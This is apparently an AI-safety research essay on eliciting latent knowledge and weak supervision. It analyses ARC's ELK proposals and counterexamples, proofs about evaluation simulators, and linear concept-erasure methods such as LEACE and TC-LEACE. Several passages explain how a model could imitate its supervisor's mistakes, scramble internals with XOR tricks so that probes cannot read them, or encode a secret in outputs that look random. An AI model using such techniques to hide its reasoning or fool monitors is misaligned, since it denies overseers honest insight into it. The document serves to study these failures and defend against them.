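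The direct translator could also fail this test, because people are usually right about simple situations. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) accepts that proposals of this kind need a definition that distinguishes predicting people from reporting well. It suggests using people's answers to questions they are unsure about, which the training data leaves out, or their estimates of their own uncertainty.

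Another honorable mention went to a proposal that penalizes the reporter for relying on what people will see. Let a be the gradient of the reporter's answer with respect to the predictor's beliefs, which is the direction in which a small change in those beliefs would change the answer most. Let P be a projection that removes every direction in which a small change would alter the predicted video. The penalty is

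$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert Pa\rVert}.$$

Suppose the beliefs are two numbers, and only the first affects the video. A reporter with the gradient (3, 4) relies on both, and its penalty is 5/4. A human simulator that uses only the video has a gradient like (3, 0). The projection reduces this gradient to zero, so the penalty is infinite.

The simulator could easily get around this, because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. It could add a tiny term to its answer that oscillates rapidly with the second number. The term would hardly change any answer, but its gradient would be large almost everywhere. The proposers found a different weakness, which is that the predictor might already contain a general model of how people react to videos, and a reporter could use that model while depending very little on the particular video.

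### The scrambled simulator

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers a human simulator with scrambled internals as a counterexample to mind-blindness and similar proposals. It argues that any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but can't easily be adapted to do anything else. The extreme case is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for rewriting programs. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell which one a rewritten version came from. A simulator scrambled this way could be reused only by running it and looking at its answers. ARC thinks much simpler scrambling would defeat each of the actual proposals.

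If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, a scrambled simulator can also be simpler and faster than the translator, even with the scrambling included. It can do badly on whatever extra task the penalty uses to detect knowledge of people. The scrambled simulator doesn't help anyone train a better detector either, because unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. A low penalty is therefore no evidence that training has found the direct translator.

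When the supervisor is weak, the training objective can favor a student that imitates the supervisor over a truthful one, rather than scoring them equally. In the proof-grading example, the imitating student's loss on the weak labels is 0.26 lower than that of a truthful student that hedges. If the adversary does equally badly against both students, the penalty term is the same for both, so the imitating student's total loss is also 0.26 lower, however large λ is.

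A simple computation is enough to scramble W. Let r be an irrelevant feature of a proof that is 1 half the time, such as whether its word count is odd. Instead of W, a layer could store r and the exclusive or (XOR) of W and r, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Each stored number is 1 half the time whatever the grade is, so a linear probe gets no information about W. A later layer can recover W exactly by comparing the two numbers.

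*Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI* describes this trick in another setting. An AI whose actions must carry no information about a password could flip coins in public and write down the XOR of the password and the flips. The message looks random on its own, but anyone who saw the flips can decode it. The post suggests a stricter rule, under which the output must reveal nothing about the password even to someone who knows an arbitrary function of the AI's input.

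That rule is hard to apply to a student. The grader's verdict depends only on the proof, so an adversary that is also given the proof can learn to predict W from the proof alone. Its success is then not evidence about the student.

The comment on the 2021 post identifies the same dilemma. An adversary that trains for long enough may learn the facts itself instead of reading them from the model, but a student can easily hide information from an adversary with little time or computing power. A powerful adversary could also work out W from a truthful student's ordinary description of a proof, and the penalty would then push the student to forget information it needs.

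### Compressing the predictor's state

Other contestants proposed limiting what the reporter can see by compressing the predictor's state into a summary detailed enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video. Without the video, the reporter would presumably have trouble working out what a person would believe after watching it.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample moves the simulation into the compressor. The compressor works out which answers a person would consider likely and encodes only those, as briefly as possible. The summary is short and reveals nothing about the video beyond what follows from the answers, but it includes all the person's mistakes. It can be shorter than an honest summary because it leaves out everything the person wouldn't understand. In the proof grader example, an ideal code needs an average of 0.72 bits per proof for the grader's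 verdict and 0.97 for the truth, so training on the grader's labels doesn't reward a compressor for keeping the truth.

ARC has more doubts about this counterexample. The most obvious version would have to enumerate every possible world, and ARC isn't sure that a practical shortcut exists. ARC expects the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. Two compression proposals won full prizes, partly because defeating them requires this extra pessimistic assumption.

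Hiding the video also doesn't necessarily hide what people will believe, because a reporter could predict their belief without knowing much about the video. Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it is.

### What the argument needs

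The scrambled simulator is a problem only if simulating and scrambling together are less complex than translating. Christiano and colleagues explain that the simulator's complexity depends on how people think, which stays fixed, while the translator's grows with the gap between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If a predictor represents a room as atoms and fields, even counting the people in it could require a complicated translation.

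Present-day students don't obviously have this problem. Burns and colleagues' linear probes could often read the true answer from the original strong model, so at least part of the translation took little computation. Simulating a smaller model's odd mistakes may well take more. For a future model supervised by people, translation could take more computation than simulation, especially if the model knows things that are hard to express in human terms.

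Scrambling also has to use little computation and still be something the adversary can't learn to undo. A small neural network would quickly learn the XOR of two numbers. Combining dozens of features in the same way would be much harder to undo, but gradient descent has trouble learning such functions, so the student would have trouble learning them too. The student does have an advantage, because its layers can learn to scramble and unscramble together, while the adversary has to keep up with a changing code.

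McCarter replies that hiding a simulation is harder than hiding its result. A reporter can keep knowledge out of its answers, and its weights might not look like a simulator's, but it still has to run the simulation on real inputs, and the detector has access to its activations while it does. This seems right. Keeping every intermediate step unreadable resembles computing on encrypted data, which is possible but far slower than ordinary computation. But the added difficulty makes the penalty work only if it is greater than the difficulty the simulator avoids by not translating, and McCarter had not fully analyzed whether the proposal works against the known counterexamples.

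The last requirement is that training finds a scrambled simulator. ARC argues that one could exist, which is enough to win its game but is little evidence of how often gradient descent would produce one. A penalty that applies from the start might stop a simulation from developing, because its early, readable stages would already be penalized. But the penalty also rewards any change that makes the information harder to read, and scrambling does this while keeping the lower loss on the weak labels. Some networks re-encode removed information when training continues.

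Scrambling can't hide the answers themselves, so an adversary given both the output S and the true answer Y would still detect a student that imitates its supervisor. But this requires trusted labels, and ARC is most concerned about situations where people can't establish the truth at all.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved toward more general questions. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether two processes inside a model could differ in kind yet be impossible to tell apart with a feasible amount of computation. It concedes that a contrived example might interest only theorists. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes to approach ELK by finding an explanation for a model's behavior, then checking whether new instances of the behavior happen for the same reason.

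### What feedback on behavior can't guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two limits on training that rewards answers an evaluator agrees with. They define an *evaluation simulator* as a model that answers as its evaluator would, and a *robustly capable* model as one that earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration.

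The first theorem applies when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model observes, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. The proof grader makes such mistakes on confident wrong proofs, where the best guess about its verdict is "accept" but the best guess about the proof is "invalid". Under some technical assumptions about the environment, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. The core of the proof is that the model is rewarded for matching the evaluator, so a model that maximizes reward gives the evaluator's answer even where the truth is different.

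The second theorem covers an evaluator who is always right in training but wrong in some situations outside it. Truthful answers and the evaluator's answers then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable model over another, it may produce the simulator.

The second theorem may not apply to a penalty on internal representations. Friedl and colleagues define a model only by how it behaves in each situation, so a plain simulator and a scrambled one count as the same model. A penalty that was reliably higher for simulators than for truthful models would end the indifference that the theorem requires. But if a scrambled simulator can avoid the penalty, the method may be indifferent again, so whether the theorem applies depends on whether ARC's counterexample works. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a model's internals to future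 work.

The first theorem applies to every model that earns the maximum reward, regardless of how it was trained. If the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes, a penalty can make it truthful only by making it fit the weak labels less closely.

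## What linear erasure guarantees and what it leaves

Linear erasure edits representations that a network has already computed. If the student is not trained afterward, it cannot scramble or re-encode information, so we can work out exactly what the edit removes. Most of the mathematics comes from research on privacy and fairness, but it holds for any pair of binary labels, including a true answer Y and a supervisor's label W.

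### The guardedness theorem

A representation H linearly guards W if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of W from H has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of W, or equivalently when H has zero covariance with W. Every linear score computed from H then has the same average for every value of W.

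If the accepted and rejected proofs have the same average representation, then for any convex loss, no linear predictor can do better than a constant. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's average representation, which is the same for both groups. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss over each group is at least the loss at that shared prediction. A constant that always outputs the shared prediction therefore does at least as well.

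For the other direction, start with a logistic regression whose weights are all zero and which gives every proof the probability p, the share of proofs that the grader accepts. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is

$$-p(1-p)\left(\bar h_{\text{accept}} - \bar h_{\text{reject}}\right),$$

where the two vectors are the average representations of accepted and rejected proofs. If they differ, a small step in the weights lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best linear predictor.

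The full theorem requires W to be categorical. If the supervisor's label is a number, such as the probability it assigns to a proof being valid, the guarantee covers only squared error.

### A grader who errs in both directions

The arithmetic is simpler with a grader that is equally accurate on valid and invalid proofs, unlike the earlier one, which accepts every valid proof. Suppose that half of 1,000 proofs are valid and that the grader judges 80% of each kind correctly. Let Y be +1 for valid and −1 for invalid, and let W be +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Their covariance is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose also that the student's representation is x = (Y, W), which contains both the truth and the grader's verdict without noise.

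LEACE on W turns (Y, W) into (Y − 0.6W, 0). The second number is now constant, and the first takes four values:

| Proofs | Y | W | Y − 0.6W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 valid, accepted | +1 | +1 | 0.4 |
| 100 valid, rejected | +1 | −1 | 1.6 |
| 100 invalid, accepted | −1 | +1 | −1.6 |
| 400 invalid, rejected | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The average among the 500 accepted proofs is (400 × 0.4 − 100 × 1.6) / 500 = 0, and the average among the rejected ones is also 0. The theorem therefore applies, and W is linearly guarded. The sign of the number still gives the truth, Y, perfectly.

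The grader's mistakes can also be recovered after erasure. The number's absolute value is 0.4 wherever the grader was right and 1.6 wherever it was wrong, which is enough to identify all 200 errors. Flipping the true answer on those 200 proofs gives W exactly. A later layer of a neural network could do this with a few neurons, so the student still has all the information it needs to imitate the grader.

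### Readers the theorem does not cover

A linear rule can still predict W fairly accurately in this example. Guessing "accept" whenever the number is positive is right on 800 of the 1,000 proofs, while a constant guess is right on 500. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. A logistic regression fitted to the same data would output 50% for every proof. The rule's 200 mistakes have values four times as large as those of its 800 successes, so any slope that lowers the total loss on the successes raises it at least as much on the mistakes.

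A classifier that gives the correct label a probability barely above 50% on every input is perfectly accurate, yet its loss is almost the same as a coin flip's. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe this extreme case in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, and therefore define a separate, accuracy-based kind of guardedness, which the edited representation in the example does not have.

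Linear erasure can also leave information in how a linear score ranks proofs. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen accepted proof above a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives 0.5. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal averages don't force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, Y − 0.6W has an AUROC of 0.64 for W. A logistic probe fitted on the edited data would still get exactly 0.5 there, because its output is constant. LEACE produces that result by design, so it isn't evidence that the information is gone.

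A linear layer followed by a choice among several answers can also recover an erased label. Ravfogel and colleagues describe four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with one value of W at two opposite corners and the other value at the other two. Both groups have the same average, so W is linearly guarded. But a classifier with four outputs can identify the corner, which determines W. The boundary between any two outputs is a straight line, but picking the largest of four scores is nonlinear. Language models choose each word this way from many thousands of options. For classifiers with only two outputs, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that guardedness limits how well W can be recovered, but they assume a stricter form of guardedness that also rules out simple cutoffs. LEACE does not provide that form, as the 80% accuracy above shows.

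The guarantee is also exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. The averages come from a sample, so on new proofs they will differ slightly. He and colleagues estimate how much. In whitened coordinates, the squared distance that remains between the two true averages is about

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

where d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser and p is the share with W = "accept". If the original signal was strong compared with the sampling error, its exact strength makes no difference. For a representation with 4,096 dimensions and an evenly split W, a linear score aimed exactly along the leftover difference would have an AUROC of about 0.82 if the eraser was fitted on 10,000 examples and 0.54 if it was fitted on a million. These are rough upper figures, since a real probe has to find the direction from limited data. At least the examples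 are cheap when W is the target, because the supervisor can label as many proofs as anyone likes.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to find it before removing it.

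### Erasing the label within each value of the truth

The example has a better solution if Y is known while fitting the eraser. The grader's verdict averages 0.6 among valid proofs and −0.6 among invalid ones. Replacing each verdict with the average for its group turns (Y, W) into (Y, 0.6Y).

After this edit, nothing distinguishes a valid proof that the grader accepts from one that it rejects. The edit preserves information about the true answer, and the size of the numbers no longer indicates where the grader erred. A reader can still guess W with 80% accuracy by assuming the grader was right, but it could do the same from the true answer alone. The edit is also smaller than LEACE's, with a mean squared change of 0.64 rather than 1.36.

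This representation does not linearly guard W in the ordinary, global sense. Its average is (0.6, 0.36) for accepted proofs and (−0.6, −0.36) for rejected ones, so a linear probe for W would succeed. The edit would therefore fail a test that measures only W. The LEACE edit that left every error visible would pass the same test.

### Why the two goals conflict

He et al. prove that this conflict is general. They consider hospitals that share numerical representations of medical images for one diagnosis but want to hide another fact about the patient. The diagnosis is W in their notation and Y here, and the fact to hide is Z in theirs and W here.

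The proof starts from the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance between H and W into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(H, W) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(H, W \mid Y)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid Y],\, \mathbb{E}[W \mid Y]\big).$$

The first part is the average covariance among proofs with the same true answer. The second arises because H and W both vary with the truth. If Y and W are coded as 0 and 1, the second part equals

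$$q(1-q)\,(\rho_1 - \rho_0)\left(\bar h_{\text{valid}} - \bar h_{\text{invalid}}\right),$$

where q is the share of valid proofs, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of valid and invalid proofs that the grader accepts.

Global guardedness makes the left side of the first equation zero. Guardedness within each value of the truth makes the first part on the right zero. If both hold, the second part must also be zero. Then either the grader accepts valid and invalid proofs equally often, so its labels carry no information about the truth, or valid and invalid proofs have the same average representation, so H contains no linear signal of the truth.

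In privacy research, the two labels may be unrelated, but a weak supervisor's labels are useful for training only because they are related to the truth. The conflict therefore applies to almost any useful supervisor. In the two-number example, the two parts for the edited first coordinate are −0.384 and +0.384. They sum to zero after LEACE because the leak among proofs with the same true answer cancels the association that comes from the truth.

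The minus sign explains why the valid proofs that the grader rejected have the highest values in the table. To equalize the averages, the edit lowers the values of accepted proofs and raises those of rejected ones. This doesn't matter when H holds the truth without noise, but with noise it makes valid and invalid proofs harder to tell apart.

He and colleagues work out the cost for scores that follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every group. Suppose a linear score ranks valid proofs above invalid ones 90% of the time before the edit, whatever the grader's verdicts, and that erasure leaves the rankings among proofs with the same verdict unchanged. With the 80% accurate grader, the score's success then changes as follows:

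- For a valid proof that the grader accepted and an invalid one that it rejected, it falls to 70%.
- For a valid proof that the grader rejected and an invalid one that it accepted, it rises to 98%.

The grader was right both times on 64% of valid–invalid pairs and wrong both times on 4%, so overall success falls from 90% to about 77%. He and colleagues found that the method predicted the loss well for linear classifiers on photographs of faces. Nonlinear classifiers lost much less, since they could still use the truth in its altered form, and they could use the erased information in the same way.

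### TC-LEACE

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the eraser that He and colleagues propose, generalizes the step from (Y, W) to (Y, 0.6Y). Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between H and W among valid and invalid proofs. The eraser is

$$r_{\text{TC}}(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P_C\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

where P_C is the orthogonal projection onto the directions Σ^(−1/2)c₁ and Σ^(−1/2)c₀. The rest of the formula is the same as in ordinary LEACE, including the average μ and covariance Σ over all proofs. Only the directions to remove are different, and there are at most two of them instead of one. Among the linear edits that bring both covariances to zero, TC-LEACE has the smallest mean squared change.

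In the example, c₁ and c₀ are both (0, 0.64), because Y doesn't vary among proofs with the same true answer. So the eraser removes only one direction and produces (Y, 0.6Y).

The covariance with W that remains after TC-LEACE is exactly what the truth accounts for:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(H', W) = (\rho_1 - \rho_0)\operatorname{Cov}(H', Y),$$

where H′ is the edited representation. Once someone knows the true answer, W and the error indicator E determine each other, so removing the linear information about W within each value of Y also removes the linear information about E.

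TC-LEACE, like the within-class version of INLP, needs trusted labels only for fitting. This is an advantage for weak supervision, where the goal is to judge proofs that nobody has checked.

The main practical problem is that erasure needs many trusted labels. The estimate of the leftover signal applies separately to valid and invalid proofs. With 10,000 trusted labels, each group in the example has 5,000 proofs, and the grader misjudged 1,000 of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a rough upper estimate of the remaining AUROC within each group is about 0.95. A probe might not reach that figure, but the guarantee, though exact on the fitting data, may be weak on new proofs. A project with only a few hundred trusted labels would have to reduce the number of dimensions first or make other assumptions about where the information is.

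TC-LEACE can also remove information about the truth. If the student stored only the sum Y + W, that sum would vary with the grader's verdict among valid proofs and among invalid ones. The eraser would have to delete it, along with all the student's information about validity. The method keeps the truth only to the extent that H represents it separately from the grader's habits. As with other linear erasure methods, a nonlinear classifier may still find the errors even when the averages within each group are equal.

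### Why SPLINCE does not escape the conflict

Another approach is to keep global guardedness and protect the truth explicitly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, search for the smallest edit that satisfies two constraints. Written as a matrix M that multiplies the centered representation, the edit must satisfy

$$M\operatorname{Cov}(H, W) = 0, \qquad M\operatorname{Cov}(H, Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(H, Y).$$

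The first constraint is linear guardedness. The second keeps the covariance with the truth exactly as it was. Holstege and colleagues call the method SPLICE, while later work calls it SPLINCE. Its solution is

$$M = \Sigma^{1/2}\, V (U^\top V)^{-1} U^\top\, \Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

The columns of U span the subspace orthogonal to the whitened covariance with W, which LEACE also keeps. The columns of V span the subspace that contains the edited points before unwhitening, which must include the whitened covariance with Y. A solution exists unless the covariances with W and Y point in the same direction.

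In the two-number example, SPLINCE turns (Y, W) into

$$\frac{Y - 0.6W}{0.64}\,(1,\; 0.6).$$

The first coordinate is the LEACE result divided by 0.64, which restores its average over valid proofs to 1, the value before any edit. But its size is 0.625 where the grader was right and 2.5 where it was wrong, so the errors are as easy to read as before.

No other choice of V would help. The left side of the covariance equation is fixed at zero, so the leak among proofs with the same true answer must equal the truth-related part with the opposite sign. Preserving more of the linear truth signal therefore makes the leak larger. For the first coordinate, dividing by 0.64 raises the truth-related part from 0.384 to 0.6, so the leak becomes −0.6.

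Holstege and colleagues also prove that if two linear edits, such as SPLINCE and LEACE, delete the same direction, a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes identical predictions after either one. The retrained weights undo the difference in scale and position. The choice of edit matters when the retraining includes regularization, or when the network's later layers stay fixed and depend on the truth signal having its original strength. A student with a fixed output layer is an example of the latter, so SPLINCE might keep its answers more accurate than LEACE would, though it still wouldn't hide the grader's errors.

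### What perfect erasure would cost

Since the linear methods leave so much for nonlinear readers, it is tempting to ask for an edit that makes H fully independent of W. This has a cost that no algorithm can avoid. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that for any classifier whose verdicts are independent of W,

$$\text{error rate when } W = \text{accept} \;+\; \text{error rate when } W = \text{reject} \;\ge\; \Delta,$$

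where Δ is the difference between the two groups' shares of valid proofs.

In the symmetric example, 80% of the accepted proofs and 20% of the rejected ones are valid, so Δ is 0.6. The classifier has to call the same share of both groups valid. If that share is half, it must be wrong about at least 30% of the proofs in each group. No other share does better overall, so its accuracy on the truth is at most 70%. The grader's own accuracy is 80%, so a student whose verdicts were fully independent of this grader's would have to be less accurate than the grader.

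The result isn't always that bad. For the grader in the earlier example, who accepts every valid proof and half of the invalid ones, Δ is 0.75, but the grader rejects only 20% of proofs. A classifier can reach 85% accuracy if all its errors are on those rejected proofs, which means calling three quarters of the clumsy wrong proofs valid even though the grader correctly rejected them.

With partial independence, the bound is weaker but the tradeoff remains. If the share that the classifier calls valid differs by δ between the two groups, the error rates must still add up to at least Δ − δ. This bound is zero for a perfectly truthful student, which has δ = Δ.

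Making H fully independent of W also does not protect against readers who know the truth. He and colleagues prove that if W is related to Y, and H is independent of W but contains any information about Y, then H must reveal something about W once Y is known. Hiding W completely from readers, whether or not they know Y, therefore requires removing all information about Y from H. This holds for all readers, linear or not.

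*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) measures in bits how much information is lost to erasure. It assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that each one determines the value of W, as in the two-number example. A perfectly erased representation can then keep at most H(X | W) bits of information about the original representation X, where H(X | W) is the uncertainty about X that remains once W is known. In the example, the original representation has 1.72 bits, and the erased one can keep at most 0.72.

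Their method for reaching the limit works when each representation in one group can be paired with an equally common one in the other. It gives both members of a pair the same code. Here, 80% of the accepted proofs are valid and 80% of the rejected ones are invalid, so valid accepted proofs share a code with invalid rejected ones. Invalid accepted proofs and valid rejected ones share the other code.

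The resulting code is the error indicator E, which is independent of W because the grader errs on 20% of the proofs in each group. It keeps the full 0.72 bits but contains no information about whether a proof is valid. A perfect erasure of the supervisor's label can therefore score best on this measure of usefulness while keeping only a record of which proofs the supervisor got wrong.

A randomized edit can keep the same amount of information and more of the truth:

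- It outputs "valid" for all 100 valid rejected proofs and a random 100 of the 400 valid accepted ones.
- It outputs "invalid" for all 100 invalid accepted proofs and a random 100 of the 400 invalid rejected ones.
- It outputs "unsure" for the remaining 600.

Each output is equally common among accepted and rejected proofs, so the edit hides W perfectly. A reader who guesses on the uncertain proofs judges 70% of all proofs correctly, the most that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows. The number of bits kept is therefore a poor guide to how truthful a student could be after erasure.

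Chowdhury and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect erasure. A representation that keeps u bits about the original X must reveal at least u − H(X | W) bits about W. In the example, the truth is 1 bit, so a representation that keeps only the truth must reveal at least 0.28 bits about the grader's verdict. The conditional edit (Y, 0.6Y) reveals exactly that much.

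## Choosing which fact about the supervisor to remove

Erasing the supervisor's label W also removes information about the truth, so a developer could try to remove something else, such as the supervisor's identity, its beliefs about questions it did not label, or its errors. These targets need different data, and any of them can turn out to contain nothing to remove.

| Target | Data needed | What else removal can delete | When the target is empty |
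|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Labels from several supervisors, with a record of who wrote each one | Features on which the supervisors differ, including useful ones | There is only one supervisor |
| Label W | Only the weak labels | Most of what the labels teach about Y | The supervisor labels everything the same way |
| Beliefs on unlabeled questions | More answers from the supervisor, or a probe that finds its beliefs in the student | Information about Y, and the ability to predict people | The student doesn't represent the supervisor's beliefs |
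| Error E | W and trusted labels for the same examples | Topic, difficulty and anything else that predicts errors | The input doesn't predict the errors |

### Identity

With only one supervisor, the supervisor's identity is constant. The adversary can predict it without using any information from the student, so the penalty never changes the student.

Even with several supervisors, the student's representation may contain nothing about which one labeled an example. If a project assigns proofs to graders at random, the text of a proof gives no clue about who graded it, and neither does anything the student computes from that text. *Adversarial Learning for Chinese NER from Crowd Annotations* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) trained against an adversary that guesses which crowd worker annotated a sentence, and had to give the adversary the worker's annotations as well as the sentence. The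 adversary can then combine the two. An "accept" on a confident wrong proof, for example, suggests a grader who is lenient about confident proofs.

Suppose ten graders all accept confident wrong proofs, and each has a different quirk. The penalty discourages the student from representing the quirks, because they help the adversary distinguish the graders. But the student can copy the leniency without penalty, because all ten graders share it.

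Language models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models that acted as judges. At that correlation, if two graders were each 80% accurate, each would make 37% of the other's errors, compared with 20% if they erred independently. The correlation was stronger among accurate frontier models, including models from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlations for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend in 130 models when they compared each one only with similarly capable models from other developers. Identity may therefore be a worse target when supervisors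 are better, because they would share more of their remaining errors.

An identity penalty can also discourage the student from representing the truth. If two graders grade equally often, and one is 80% accurate and the other 60%, a mistaken label is twice as likely to come from the less accurate one. Representing the truth therefore helps the adversary guess the grader, because it makes mistaken labels easier to spot. The effect is small in this case, about 0.035 bits per proof.

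### The supervisor's label

W is the easiest target to get data for, since every training example has one. The trouble is that the student is also training to predict it. Suppose that the adversary has the same architecture as the student's label predictor and that both predict W from H as well as they can. Their losses are then the same number, L, and the objective for the layers that produce H becomes

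$$L - \lambda L = (1 - \lambda)L.$$

No value of λ separates the grader's knowledge from its mistakes. If λ is below 1, those layers still learn to make W predictable, but with smaller gradients. If λ is above 1, they learn to make W unpredictable and lose much of Y too.

The supervisor's knowledge can be worth keeping even when the student is the stronger model. Goel and colleagues trained students on weak labels for 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the weak supervisor got right and a strong model trained on true answers got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the students picked up from their supervisors, although ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of it.

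TC-LEACE removes only the information about W that remains once Y is known. This amounts to removing E within each value of Y, and it requires the same trusted labels.

### Two meanings of "do not predict where the supervisor errs"

E seems like the most precise target, since the grader's errors are exactly what the student shouldn't copy. However, a student can carry information about E for two opposite reasons. If it copies the grader, its verdicts are wrong where the grader's are. If its verdicts are correct, comparing them with the labels reveals the grader's errors. A penalty should discourage copying without discouraging correct verdicts, and whether it does depends on what else the adversary receives.

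The grader in this example again misjudges 20% of valid proofs and 20% of invalid ones, and there are equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs. Its errors don't depend on whether a proof is valid, but other features of the proofs predict them, and the student could learn those features. The table shows how many bits of information about E an ideal adversary can get, out of 0.72. The last two columns are for the earlier grader with one-sided errors, which accepts every valid proof and half of the invalid ones. S is a plain verdict throughout.

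| Adversary receives | Balanced errors, truthful student | Balanced errors, imitating student | One-sided errors, truthful student | One-sided errors, imitating student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S alone | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| S and W | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| S and Y | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

With balanced errors, an adversary that receives S alone learns nothing from either student, so the penalty favors neither truth nor imitation. An adversary that also receives W penalizes the truthful student, whose verdict differs from W exactly where the grader was wrong. Giving the adversary W is an easy mistake to make because W is available for every example and seems like a natural input. Only an adversary that also receives Y penalizes imitation.

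With one-sided errors, Y predicts E, so an adversary that receives only S favors the imitating student, as in the earlier comparison of losses. The truthful student's 0.32 in the bottom row comes entirely from Y, so only the imitating student's extra 0.40 bits affect the penalty.

Real graders' errors range from nearly balanced to very one-sided. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that its three best judges, all small language models, made roughly 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. If such a judge erred on 20% of an even mix of right and wrong answers, a truthful student's verdicts would reveal only about 0.01 bits about E. In the proof-grading test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 misjudged 3.6% of valid proofs and 62.1% of invalid ones. On an even mix of those proofs, a truthful student would reveal 0.32 bits and an imitating one 0.06, a gap almost as lopsided as the invented grader's.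 *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this pattern of errors "agreeableness bias" and describes it as typical of language models that judge other models' answers.

### Errors that coincide with something useful

Even if the adversary is given Y, penalizing information about E can remove information the student needs. Suppose that half of the proofs are hard, and that the grader misjudges 35% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones, whether or not they are valid. Difficulty alone then provides 0.11 bits about E, which an adversary that already has Y can still use. If the adversary reads H, the penalty pushes the student to stop representing how hard a proof is. If the grader's weakness is geometry, the student has to stop representing which proofs are about geometry, though it may need that information to check them.

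Even an adversary that receives only S and Y can infer which proofs are hard when S is a probability, as it often is, instead of a plain verdict. A truthful student that gives the right verdict 95% on easy proofs and 70% on hard ones reveals which are hard, and the penalty rewards it for reporting equal confidence on both. A student that makes some honest mistakes has a similar problem, since its mistakes tend to fall on the same hard proofs as the grader's. It could lower the penalty by making extra mistakes on easy proofs.

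One remedy is to give the adversary a difficulty rating or topic label along with Y. The penalty then covers only the supervisor information that the student adds beyond these inputs. In the example, that leaves 0.61 of the 0.72 bits, so an imitating student would still be penalized for most of what it copies. But the developer has to know which features to include.

Linear erasure can fail to remove E. Suppose H is (Y, W) for the balanced grader. The 200 errors include equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs and equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones, so the average representation is the same whether E is 0 or 1. H therefore already guards E linearly, and LEACE leaves H unchanged, even though Y and W together determine E exactly.

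For the one-sided grader, with Y and W coded as 0 and 1, LEACE does make an edit, but an unhelpful one. It keeps only Y + 3W, which is 4 for valid proofs, 3 for confident wrong ones and 0 for clumsy wrong ones. After the edit, confident wrong proofs are much closer to valid proofs than to clumsy wrong ones, which nearly matches the grader's labels. Erasing E separately within each value of Y avoids both problems.

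### Do models represent other agents' beliefs separately?

When the supervisor is a small model, its beliefs are hardly a separate target from its labels, because a developer can get a label for any question by running the model. People's beliefs cover far more than they could write down as labels, and a student that has learned how a person thinks might predict their mistakes on tasks with no labels. To remove this general knowledge of the person, a developer would have to find it inside the student, and it would have to be separate from the student's representation of the truth.

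The evidence that models represent what is true separately from what someone believes comes mostly from language models reading short stories, with no weak supervisor involved. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. Zhu and colleagues studied Mistral-7B, a small model, and trained linear probes on each of its attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. The probes predicted whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads could predict the truth. On most heads they predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate.

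Zhu and colleagues then changed the activations of the most informative heads to see whether the model used this information. Pushing them along the direction found by a probe for Noor's belief made almost no difference. Pushing them along a direction for "Noor believes it, but it is false" raised accuracy from 33% to 66% on questions about false beliefs and lowered it from 95% to 85% on questions about true ones. So the direction that best reveals a belief may not affect the model's answers, and erasing it might accomplish little.

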